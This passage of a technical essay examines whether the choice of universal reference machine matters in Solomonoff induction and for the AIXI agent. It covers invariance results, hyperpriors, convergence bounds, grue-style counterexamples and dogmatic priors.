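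But no such distribution exists. To prove this, Müller constructs a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each machine Mᵢ examines the next i input bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine U, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving along the series is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂, 7/8 at M₃, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a process that starts at M₁ has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. Every universal machine can reach every other, so a process that starts at any of them may never return to it, and the long-run probability of each machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

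Some restricted sets of machines have a stationary distribution. Suppose A remains A after a 0 and turns into B after a 1, while B turns into A after either bit. In the long run, the process spends two thirds of its time at A and one third at B, wherever it starts. In any such set, interpreter lengths limit how much these shares, or weights, can differ between machines. If C and D each have a 10-bit interpreter for the other, their weights differ by a factor of at most 1,024.

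Müller knows of no interesting example of such a set, and his definitions imply that none can contain a fully universal machine. Every member of a set must be able to reach every other, and the set must include every machine on a route between two members. Universal machines can all reach one another, so a set that contained one would have to consist of exactly the universal machines, and for these the process has no stationary distribution. The theory therefore works only for sets of non-universal machines, which can't serve as reference machines.

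### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof also applies to the other tests based on interpreters. Let σ be a computable rule that renames strings, for example by exchanging s with a string of a million zeros and leaving all others unchanged. For any machine C, let σC be the machine that runs C and then renames the output. If a prefix makes C imitate D, the same prefix makes σC imitate σD. Renaming the outputs of every machine therefore leaves all interpreter lengths between them unchanged.

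A stationary distribution over all universal machines would therefore have to give C and its renamed version σC the same probability. C has infinitely many renamed versions, so these equal probabilities would all have to be zero to keep their sum from exceeding one. If a restricted set of machines does have a stationary distribution, renaming its members produces another set that also has one. In the second set, s has the probability that the million zeros had in the first.

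U_nice and σU_nice need exactly the same number of extra bits to run each other's programs, so the asymmetry that counted against U_bad is absent here. σ is complicated because it contains s, but that is not a reason to call σU_nice unnatural, since relative to σU_nice, U_nice is the machine with a complicated renaming built in.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. He proves this for his own process, and the symmetry extends the proof to any test that uses only interpreter lengths. For other kinds of test, he argues by analogy with physics. To measure the complexity of a gas, we must encode the positions and velocities of its particles as a string, and we can list either first and choose among many number formats. Two such encodings differ by a computable renaming. A test could avoid the symmetry by examining the outputs and requiring a million zeros to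 be simple, but this would build in a judgment about which strings are simple.

### Averaging over machines

If no machine is special, one could spread the bets. Young studies a predictor, Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction, that gives each universal machine Uᵢ a weight H(Uᵢ) and averages their priors:

P_H(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) P_Uᵢ(x)

The weights H form a "hyperprior", a prior over priors. Averaging offers some protection against a poor choice of machine. Suppose a hypothesis takes 20 bits on U and 30 on V, and each machine has weight 1/2. The average of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰ is slightly more than 2⁻²¹, so the mixture treats the hypothesis as if it took just under 21 bits. With two equally weighted machines, averaging adds at most one bit to the shorter of the two lengths.

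There are infinitely many universal machines, however, so their weights can't all be equal and must shrink toward zero, as the weights of programs do. Someone has to decide whether U_bad gets a weight of 1/2 or 2^(−1,000,000). Young shows that choosing the weights amounts to choosing a reference machine. If a program can approximate the weights from below, the mixture is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Such a machine could read a code for one of the Uᵢ, with shorter codes for the heavier ones, and then run that Uᵢ on the rest of the input.

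Conversely, any Solomonoff prior can be written as a mixture in which every universal machine has positive weight. Young starts with a prior ξ and some mixture c of this kind. Because ξ already gives a little weight to c, he can subtract part of that weight and rescale the rest to get a new prior ξ′. A mixture that gives nearly all its weight to ξ′ and the small remainder to c then equals ξ exactly. Requiring an average over all universal machines therefore doesn't rule out any Solomonoff prior, not even the one that U_bad defines. Adding non-universal machines to the average doesn't change the class of priors either.

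Young sees this as a partial answer to Hutter's search for natural machines. If some smaller class of machines has properties that help with induction, the weights its members give the universal machines must be restricted. Averaging doesn't supply that restriction, so it must come from something else.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for absolute simplicity. They first argue that we can't choose a bias from experience alone. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we have seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people expect it to take 0 to 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits the data and takes 0 to 9. For each possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ functions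 fit the data. Success on earlier problems doesn't help without a further assumption, because learning which bias works is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

One proposal is to favour predictors that are accessible to the agent, given its knowledge and resources. The inaccessibility of a piece of information is the length of the shortest pointer to it. Someone with no resources can point to *Hamlet* only by writing out the text. Someone with the decompression program can use a compressed file, which is shorter. Someone with internet access needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. Next year's stock prices have no short pointer for anyone.

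Formally, an agent's "information vantage point" is a universal machine U with a second input tape, q, that holds all the information available to the agent, such as a snapshot of the web. M^q(x) is the probability that U prints data beginning with x when it has access to q and its program consists of random bits. The loss of a predictor ν on x is log₂(1/ν(x)), so it is small if ν gave the data a high probability. If μ_p is a rival predictor with code p, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

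loss of M^q on x − loss of μ_p on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant that depends only on U.

The term MI^q(p : x) is log₂ of M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x), where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. It measures how many bits about the data x the rival's code p adds to q. A rival can win by more than the constant only if its code contains such information. For example, a rival whose code contains 1,000 bits of next year's sports results can win by about 1,000 bits. A long code doesn't help by itself. A randomised predictor may contain infinitely many coin tosses, but they normally carry no information about x. A sharper version of the bound also subtracts the information about x that q contains and p does not.

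A short program can't generate a rival predictor p that contains much information about x either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if a program of r bits generates p, even with random bits, the average of MI^q(p : x) is at most r plus a constant. Their guarantee is that no predictor the agent could realistically have used would have done much better than M^q, though M^q may still predict badly.

### What the base machine still costs

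The bound still contains a constant that depends on U. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that fixing U is only a weak commitment, because an agent with access to a better machine can store an interpreter for it in q. U then needs only the address where the interpreter begins and a program that looks it up. In one code they describe, the number n takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so an address of one million takes 39 bits. An interpreter for a practical programming language might take 100,000 bits to write out, so the program is much shorter if q already contains the interpreter.

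There is still the look-up program, which can be arbitrarily long if U is badly chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable choice of U can also make all the constants in their paper small, but this moves information into the machine, as in the constructions of Bauwens and colleagues.

As with description lengths, the constant matters most for short data. M^q assigns every string of n bits a probability of at least 2^(−n), up to a constant factor, so its loss on 64 bits of data is at most 64 plus a constant. If the constant in the regret bound is 100, the bound is useless for those 64 bits.

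The layout of q is also a choice. Two snapshots can hold the same files in different orders, and files near the beginning have shorter addresses. Ebtekar and colleagues make a related point about Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. The library is useless as background information unless its arrangement gives some books a special place, because directions to a particular book would otherwise be as complex as its text. For an agent with no background information, q is blank and the original question about U remains.

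Even so, the proposal makes some of the arbitrariness easier to discuss, because it replaces the question of whether Python is natural, which may have no answer, with the factual question of whether an agent has a Python interpreter. The drawback is that two agents with different information will measure complexity differently without either being wrong.

### The machine as the prior

Subjective Bayesians would not expect a natural machine to exist. They hold that rationality requires people to have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, but does not dictate their starting probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026) defends a similar conclusion in *Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that the prior expresses assumptions about the world that have no ultimate justification, and that choosing a universal machine is one way of writing them down.

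He supports this with a representation theorem. The Solomonoff priors that we get by varying the universal machine are exactly the mixtures that we get by varying the computable weights on a standard list of hypotheses, so choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing weights. The program bits don't have to come from a fair coin either. With a suitable restriction on the machines, a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten generates the same class of priors, even though it can make a long program full of 1s more likely than a shorter one full of 0s. The connection between high probability and short programs therefore depends on how we describe these priors.

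The connection between simplicity and prediction is also too easy to establish. For any probability distribution over strings, some code gives short codewords to probable strings, so every predictor favours simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a most natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He makes a similar objection to treating Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine on which the method counts as an approximation of that ideal, so the advice rules out no computable method until we specify the machine.

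This fits the results of Müller and Young better than any proposal for a natural machine does. It also explains what is wrong with U_bad without calling it unnatural. Someone who adopts U_bad assigns a probability of more than one half to the appearance of a particular million-bit string, s. Almost nobody believes this, so almost nobody should use U_bad. But someone who has already seen s and expects to see it again might reasonably use a similar machine.

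Subjectivists therefore cannot use description length to settle a disagreement about which hypothesis is simpler. If two people use different machines, each can only ask the other to defend the expectations built into their machine. Ebtekar and colleagues require somewhat more, since they hold that a prior that ignores available information is open to criticism even if it is coherent. But they do not arrive at a single prior either, because M^q still depends on U, and their theorem holds for every universal U, with a constant specific to each U.

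## Does the choice of machine stop mattering for prediction?

Two people with different reference machines start with different expectations, and no argument so far has shown that either is wrong. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach often reply that the two people's predictions will converge given enough shared data. This reply relies on a theorem of Solomonoff's, whose proof also shows how much a bad choice of machine can worsen predictions.

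### The price of a bad machine

Let U and V be universal monotone machines, let v be the string that makes U imitate V, and feed U with coin tosses. The tosses begin with v with probability 2^(−ℓ(v)), and after that U does whatever V does with random input. Therefore

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(v)) M_V(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance, and it also holds with the machines swapped. If neither interpreter is longer than c bits, the two Solomonoff priors differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ on every string of any length. *Realism about the external world* shows how unusual this bound is by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 51% of the time. The second coin is 400 million times more likely to land heads 1,000 times in a row, and the ratio keeps growing as the run gets longer.

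The same argument compares a Solomonoff prior with the true source of the data. Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, and let K_U(μ) be the length of the shortest program that makes U turn coin tosses into data with that distribution. The tosses begin with this program with probability 2^(−K_U(μ)), so M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(μ)) μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

log₂( μ(x) / M_U(x) ) ≤ K_U(μ) for every string x.

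The left side is the number of bits by which the loss of M_U on x exceeds the loss of someone who knows μ. Since the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, this excess is a sum over time steps. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the remaining steps. Averaged over data from μ, each term of the sum becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By a standard inequality, the squared error of a prediction is at most ln 2 times this divergence. Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

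expected total squared error of M_U ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2.

The squared error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability, summed over the two possible bits. Predicting 1/2 for a bit that is certain gives an error of 1/2, and a confident wrong prediction gives an error of almost 2. The bound stays finite even if the data go on forever, so the errors shrink toward zero with probability one.

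The bound depends on the machine through K_U(μ), which is at most K_V(μ) + ℓ(v), so each bit of the interpreter adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Tromp's 130-bit interpreter adds at most 90, which equals the error from predicting 1/2 for 180 bits that are certain. Bauwens and colleagues estimate that interpreters for practical languages take up to 100,000 bits. One that long could add 69,000, equal to the error from about 139,000 such predictions. That makes the bound useless for a predictor that will see only a few thousand bits, but it is negligible over trillions of bits.

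### Green, grue and the 101st bit

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error but not how late the errors can come. Suppose the hypothesis "all zeros" takes 20 bits on U and 40 on V, while "100 zeros, then ones" takes 40 bits on U and 20 on V. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the odds are 2²⁰ to 1 (about a million to one) in favour of "all zeros" on U and against it on V.

Now 100 zeros arrive. Both hypotheses gave these data probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds on each machine unchanged. For bit 101, U's prior gives a zero a probability of about 0.999999, and V's gives it about 0.000001. If the bit is a zero, it refutes "100 zeros, then ones", so V's prior loses 20 bits on that one prediction and the two priors agree from then on. If the bit is a one, U's prior loses the 20 bits instead.

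The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about ordinary language in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses give different predictions for later emeralds. "Grue" seems the more complicated word because its definition mentions a date. But in a language with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention the date. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the example to reference machines and calls a machine "gruesome" if it favours hypotheses like "all emeralds are grue", as V does.

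A gruesome machine could repeatedly assign odds of 2²⁰ to 1 to a switch that doesn't happen, first after 100 zeros, then after 200, then after 300. It loses 20 bits with each failure, but dominance limits the total loss. If "all zeros" takes 20 bits on U and V needs 180 bits to run U's programs, then V's prior can lose at most 200 bits on a sequence of zeros, which is enough for ten such failures. This limits the number of failures but not how late they can occur. With "a billion zeros, then ones" in place of the original hypothesis, the first failure would come after a billion correct predictions.

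One bit is enough to decide between the hypotheses in the example because each rules out what the other predicts. Evidence accumulates more slowly when the hypotheses only assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, each toss shifts the odds toward the true hypothesis by 0.029 bits on average. Overcoming initial odds of 2²⁰ to 1 against the true hypothesis then takes about 690 tosses.

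Less contrived machines show a milder version of the same effect. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the Solomonoff probability that a run of n identical bits breaks off at the next bit is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A break is more probable after 1,000,000 bits than after 982,093 because the first number has a shorter description, though both probabilities are tiny. Which numbers have short descriptions depends on the machine, and V behaves like a machine on which 100 has a very short one.

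In all these cases, the predictor receives the deciding bit whatever it predicted. An agent that chooses its own observations may never receive that bit, and Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI.

### What convergence leaves open

If the data come from a computable distribution μ, the predictions of the priors defined by two fixed machines U and V converge with probability one to those of μ, and so to each other. Sterkenburg points out several limits of this result.

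The guarantee assumes a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not under the computability restrictions that statisticians are under. Part of the guarantee holds without this assumption. Dominance holds for every string, so the total losses of the two priors never differ by more than c bits, even on uncomputable data.

The limit on the difference in total loss doesn't force the predictions to agree. U's prior might give the actual next bit a probability of 0.6 while V's gives it 0.5, and at the following step the probabilities might be swapped. Each step shifts the difference by 0.26 bits, in alternating directions, so this could continue forever without exceeding the limit. Sterkenburg has shown that for each pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which the predictions never converge. No computable source produces such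 sequences with positive probability, so no program can print one.

Some of these exceptions are random with respect to μ in the sense of Per Martin-Löf. For fair coin tosses, the random sequences in this sense are the incompressible infinite sequences described earlier. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) constructed a prior of Solomonoff's type that fails to converge on one of them, and Tor Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every such prior fails on some random sequence. A sequence can therefore pass every algorithmic test for being a typical series of coin tosses and still keep a Solomonoff predictor from settling on 1/2. The chance of meeting such a sequence is zero, so this matters little in practice, but it means that convergence with probability one does not guarantee convergence on all normal data.

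For anyone with a finite record, it matters more whether the machines or the string are chosen first. If the machines are chosen first, c is fixed, and its effect per bit shrinks as the record grows. With c = 1,000, the average losses per bit differ by at most 0.001 after a million bits. Sterkenburg points out that if the string is chosen first, someone can then pick two machines whose priors give it probabilities in any ratio.

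The *Treatise* grants that the machine matters for "short" sequences, but how long a sequence must be before the machine stops mattering depends on the machines. A hundred zeros are too few for V, and a billion are too few for the machine that favours a switch after a billion. *Realism about the external world* responds that the machine must stay the same as more bits come in, and that only claims that hold on every universal machine count as predictions. It compares this with a method in physics that works when some parameter is small, although "small" has no exact definition. This is coherent as a rule for doing theory, but it doesn't give a number to someone who has 100 zeros and wants to bet on the next bit.

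More practically, the *Treatise* suggests putting everything we already know, perhaps all of science, in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short. It also reports a bound that shows when this helps. After a record x of n bits, the expected error from then on is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can read x. Suppose the data are one image repeated forever, and the image takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on the total error is about 690,000. After the image has appeared once, K(μ|x) is tiny, because the program only has to copy the image from x. A record that contains an interpreter for a better machine helps in the same way, as in the proposal of Ebtekar and colleagues.

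Background knowledge helps less against grue. The hypothesis that everything proceeds normally until bit 101 and then changes fits all the science recorded up to bit 100. General patterns in that record may make a sudden change take longer to describe, but whether the description is long enough to count heavily against the hypothesis again depends on the machine.

### Is simplicity doing any work?

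Solomonoff's predictor provably learns every computable source, but this does not depend on its preference for short programs. The proof above uses program length only to give μ a positive weight. Any mixture that gives μ a weight w > 0 satisfies the same inequality with log₂(1/w) in place of K_U(μ). We could give the largest weights to a thousand convoluted hypotheses, and as long as μ kept a positive weight, the mixture's predictions would still converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

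Sterkenburg concludes that dominance accounts for the predictor's reliability and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. His representation theorem, described earlier, supports this. If the weights on the standard list of hypotheses are computable, even the mixture that favours the thousand convoluted hypotheses is a Solomonoff prior for a machine on which those hypotheses have short programs.

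A defender of simplicity can answer that convergence is a low standard and that the size of the bound matters too. Suppose the n-th hypothesis gets weight 1/(n(n + 1)). Hypothesis number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ then has a bound of about 2,000 bits. Weights based on description length give a far smaller bound, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can be described in a few dozen bits. This advantage is general. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* credits Cole Wyeth with explaining why the Solomonoff prior gives the best prediction bound, up to a constant, among all priors that a program can approximate from below.

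The plain weights share this advantage if the list is rich enough. The standard list contains everything that a monotone machine can produce from random input, including the Solomonoff priors themselves. If one of them is in place 50, the plain weights give it 1/2,550, and the whole mixture loses at most about 11 bits more than that prior does. The same bound therefore holds, up to a constant, even though the weights don't favour simplicity. It comes from the range of hypotheses on the list. Favouring short programs can still be sensible if the source is simple on one's own machine, but its success then depends on a fact about the world that the theorem doesn't establish.

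### A dilemma about approximation

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. Neth observes that its defenders answer this problem by pointing to computable approximations, and answer the dependence on the machine by pointing to convergence. According to Neth, the two replies conflict because the approximations do not always converge.

The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor B, we can build a sequence by computing B's probabilities for the next bit and always choosing the bit to which B gives the lower probability, or 0 if they are tied. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet B gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step and it never learns the pattern.

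Another computable predictor, A, can include this sequence among its hypotheses and learn it. A's probability for the correct next bit then approaches 1, while B's never rises above 1/2, although both see the same data. Both count as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor on a suitable machine, since every computable method does. Neth warns that this can lead to polarization, where two people disagree more as their shared evidence grows. The theorem that was supposed to show that the choice of machine is harmless doesn't apply to any method they could use.

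Improving the approximation as the data come in, say by doubling the permitted running time after every thousand bits, doesn't help. A predictor with a computable schedule of improvements is still a single computable predictor, so Putnam's construction applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that without a computable schedule the method can't be carried out. A user who waits for a good value can't tell when to stop. The probability of a whole string can be approximated from below, so later estimates are never worse, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can move away from the true value.

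There seems to be no direct published reply to Neth, but a partial one is possible. If A and B are both mixtures that give positive weight to the true source, both converge to it, so they can disagree permanently only if at least one of them omits that source. Putnam's sequence also takes a lot of computation, since producing each bit requires running B. A predictor with large computing resources would encounter the sequence only in an environment that can compute more than the predictor can, for instance when it faces an opponent that simulates it. Two approximations that use a lot of computation might agree quite well on data from processes that use little.

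*Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (2022) shows that if two computable priors agree, in a precise sense, about which infinite sequences are random, their probabilities almost surely merge as data accumulate. This result and the point about overlapping mixtures both give narrower guarantees than one covering all computable sources. Both also require the two predictors to have something in common from the start, which approximations based on different machines may not have.

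The *Treatise* also defends the theory by arguing that an unreachable ideal can still guide practice. No computer can search the complete tree of possible chess games, which would give perfect play, yet chess programs became excellent by searching parts of it. This analogy answers the objection that Solomonoff's ideal is uncomputable, but not the objection that it depends on the choice of machine. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so all chess programs approximate the same ideal, whereas Solomonoff's theory gives a different ideal for each universal machine. Neth argues that computable approximations to these ideals need not converge on the same predictions.

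### What happens to learned approximations

Li and Teng examine how much a predictor trained on data from a mixture loses when it is very close to the ideal. They build on a 2024 proposal by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues to train neural networks on the output of random programs. With perfect training, the network's predictions would equal those of the Solomonoff mixture ξ for the machine that ran the programs. In practice, training leaves an error η, the number of bits by which the network's total loss exceeds that of ξ, averaged over sequences drawn from ξ.

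If we test the network on environments drawn from the same prior, the average squared error rises by at most η ln 2. In a single environment μ, however, it can rise by order η · 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments, some predictor with training error at most η has an increase this large. Suppose an opening string has probability 2⁻⁴⁰ under ξ, and we replace the 2⁴⁰ predictions after it, about a trillion, with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of error, and only if the data begin with that string, so η is at most 1. In an environment that always begins with that string, all trillion of those predictions are coin tosses.

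The choice of machine decides which environments are rare. Suppose that training uses U's prior and testing uses V's, and that the description lengths of environments differ by at most c bits between them. The factor 2^(−K) can then differ by at most 2ᶜ. Li and Teng also rescale the weights to add up to one, and the two scaling factors can differ by another 2ᶜ, so V's prior gives an environment at most 4ᶜ times the weight that U's does. Compared with a predictor built for V's prior, the average squared error on the test is higher by at most

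ln 2 · ( √(2c) + √(4ᶜ η) )².

With perfect training, η is zero and the cost is 2c ln 2, which grows in proportion to c. With imperfect training, the cost is of order c + 4ᶜη, and the second term soon dwarfs the first:

| c in bits | Maximum cost with perfect training | 4ᶜ | η needed to keep 4ᶜη at 1 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1,024 | about 0.001 |
| 10 | 14 | about a million | about one millionth |
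| 20 | 28 | about 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² |
| 130 | 180 | about 10⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁸ |

The last row uses the shorter of Tromp's two interpreters, although c has to cover both directions. For a sequence of a million bits, the total squared error cannot exceed two million. If η were 1, the average excess would be only a millionth of a bit per prediction, which is excellent training by ordinary standards. Yet the formula allows an extra error of about 730,000 at c = 10 and more than two million at c = 11, where it no longer guarantees anything.

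These figures are upper limits, and typical pairs of machines may do better. But exponential growth can occur. For example, V could reserve a one-bit program for one of the environments for which Li and Teng prove the large error, and run U's programs when they are preceded by a 1. That environment would then make up at least half of V's prior, and the average error on the test would be of order η · 2ᶜ or more.

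The exact predictor avoids this because a low starting weight adds to its loss only once. Each surprise shifts weight toward the true hypothesis, and after c bits of loss the disadvantage is gone. A trained network has to learn to shift weight this way from examples, and if U's prior makes an environment a billion times rarer, the training data contains a billion times fewer examples of it.

As a remedy, Li and Teng analyse changing the training data. If half the sequences come from U's prior and half from V's, neither prior gives any environment more than twice the weight that the training mixture gives it, so 2 replaces 4ᶜ in the formula. With η = 1, the extra error on either test is at most about 4, however long the interpreters are. For a thousand machines with equal shares, the limit is about 840. This method applies the average over machines that Young studied to the training data,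 and someone still has to choose which machines to include. For a machine outside the mixture, the limit again grows exponentially with its distance from the machines inside.

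## Does it stop mattering for an agent that acts?

Unlike a predictor, an agent helps decide what it observes. If a bad prior leads the agent to avoid the observations that would correct that prior, the error can last forever.

### AIXI and its score

The standard setting for this question is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is a program that reads the agent's actions, may use random bits, and produces the observations and rewards.

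The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On a reference machine U, each environment gets a weight w_U(ν) of about 2^(−K_U(ν)), as in the Solomonoff prior. AIXI is a policy that maximises the weighted sum

Υ_U(π) = Σ w_U(ν) · value(π, ν), taken over all environments ν.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed Υ_U as a measure of intelligence, which they described as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence by construction if the agent and the score use the same machine.

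No computer can run AIXI, but discounting future rewards lets computable policies score almost as well. If each step's reward counts 99% as much as the previous one's, rewards after step 1,000 carry less than 0.005% of the total weight. A policy that looks up AIXI's first 1,000 actions in a table and then acts arbitrarily scores within 0.00005 of AIXI.

### Evidence about one policy at a time

AIXI does learn in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. The guarantee doesn't extend to other policies.

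Suppose an agent faces two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right one always gives 1, but the agent's prior assigns 90% to the hypothesis that anyone who pulls the right lever gets nothing from then on. Pulling the right lever is therefore worth at most 0.1 to the agent, so it pulls the left one. The left lever gives 0.5 whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the agent still assigns it 90% after a million pulls. A predictor watching someone else try both levers would reject the hypothesis at the first reward from the right one.

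### Two bad machines

Leike and Hutter built reference machines on which this weakness makes AIXI fail drastically. Their "indifference prior" is for an agent that cares about only the first m steps. Let the actions be 0 and 1. The machine reads m bits of its input and runs U on the rest, flipping the agent's t-th action if the t-th of those m bits is 1. Under the prior, the input bits are fair coin tosses, so the actions that reach U are too, whatever the agent chose. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

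This machine is universal because after m zeros it runs any program of U unchanged. But this requires about m extra bits, and the trick fails if the agent's lifetime is then extended. A limit on the length of interpreters would exclude this machine for any long-lived agent.

The "dogmatic prior" needs far fewer bits. It is built from any computable policy π, such as "always take action 0". Every environment has a trapped copy, which behaves like the original while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The machine U_dog reads seven bits, then runs U on the rest of the input, adding the trap unless all seven bits are zero. The resulting prior gives weight 1/128 to the ordinary mixture of environments and 127/128 to the mixture of their trapped copies.

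As long as the agent follows π, the two mixtures assign the same probability P to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the trapped mixture after any such history is

(127/128) P / ( (127/128) P + (1/128) P ) = 127/128.

The weight stays the same however many steps have passed. Deviating from π has a value of 0 under the trapped mixture and at most 1 under the ordinary one, so its overall value is at most 1/128, or about 0.008. The value of following π equals its value under the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore follows π whenever that value is above 0.01, and may deviate otherwise.

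In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right averages 1/3, so AIXI with that policy as its dogma does worse than random guessing, which averages 1/2. In another example, AIXI chooses among several levers and can get stuck on any lever whose reward is above the threshold, even if another lever's reward is fifty times as large.

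### Why short interpreters don't help

U_dog needs only seven extra bits to run U's programs, since −log₂ 0.01 is about 6.6. For prediction, seven bits would add at most 4.9 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error. The two priors give the same predictions along the history that the agent sees. The damage comes entirely from the agent's expectations about actions it never takes.

A seven-bit interpreter guarantees that the good prior starts with at least 1/128 of the weight. A predictor recovers from a low starting weight as data arrive, but the dogmatic agent never gets the data it would need, so the weight stays at 1/128. Each further bit in the interpreter can halve the threshold reward at which the agent stays obedient. A threshold of one in a million takes 20 bits, and a rule allowing interpreters of up to 500 bits would permit thresholds as low as 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

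We could also require U to have a short interpreter for U_dog. That interpreter has to describe U, the policy π and the threshold, so the requirement excludes dogmas that take a long program to state, but not "Always take action 0", which takes a very short one. Someone still has to choose the standard U, as with other tests based on interpreters. Leike and Hutter propose treating their own constructions as examples of unnatural machines.

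### What is left of AIXI's optimality?

With a low enough threshold, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI almost equivalent to any computable policy π we choose. Because of discounting, only a finite number of steps matter much, and there are finitely many histories of that length. We can therefore set the threshold below the value of π under the ordinary mixture after every one of these histories. AIXI then copies π for those steps, and its value is as close to that of π as we want in every environment.

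This makes the intelligence score depend on the machine almost without limit. If we score agents on a fixed machine U, some computable policy scores nearly as low as any policy can. AIXI with that policy as its dogma gets nearly the same score, although it is the most intelligent agent possible by its own machine's measure. Conversely, "do nothing" can come arbitrarily close to the top score if we measure intelligence on a machine whose AIXI does nothing.

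We can also keep a sensible AIXI and change only the weights used to score it. If AIXI's first action is a, we can give weight 0.999 to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a first action of a, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property involves no weights, so it doesn't depend on the machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. An environment can replay the observations and rewards of that history, then give a reward of 1 forever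 if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program needs only a finite history and one action. π does better in it than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption.

Hutter predicted in his 2005 book that AIXI would turn out to be universally optimal. Leike (2016) concludes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

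The most extreme failures all come from machines built to produce them, such as U_dog, and one can fairly object that nobody would choose such a machine. But a milder failure occurs on every machine. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense and extended the result to any static prior. The cause is what Orseau calls the "good enough effect", in which the agent at some point judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring.

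Leike gives a proof for an environment with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2. Choosing action B at step t leads to a run of zero rewards so long that the rewards after it make up at most 1/t of the remaining discounted total. Suppose AIXI chose B infinitely often. Its true value at those steps would shrink toward zero, and so would its own estimate, because the estimate converges to the true value. But AIXI always gives the real environment at least some fixed weight w, and choosing A forever is worth 1/2 there, so its estimate for its best policy must always be at least w/2. This contradiction shows that AIXI chooses B only finitely often.

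We can change the environment so that B starts to lead to a reward of 1 forever, but only after AIXI has tried it for the last time. AIXI has seen the same history as before, so it keeps choosing A and earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1. The reference machine affects when AIXI stops trying B, but for every machine there is an environment in which AIXI stops too early.

### The same lengths, a different agent

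The dogmatic prior requires a few extra bits, but Leike also describes a "Gödel prior" that requires none in one direction. It targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that uses a program only if a proof of limited length shows that the program doesn't overestimate its expected reward.

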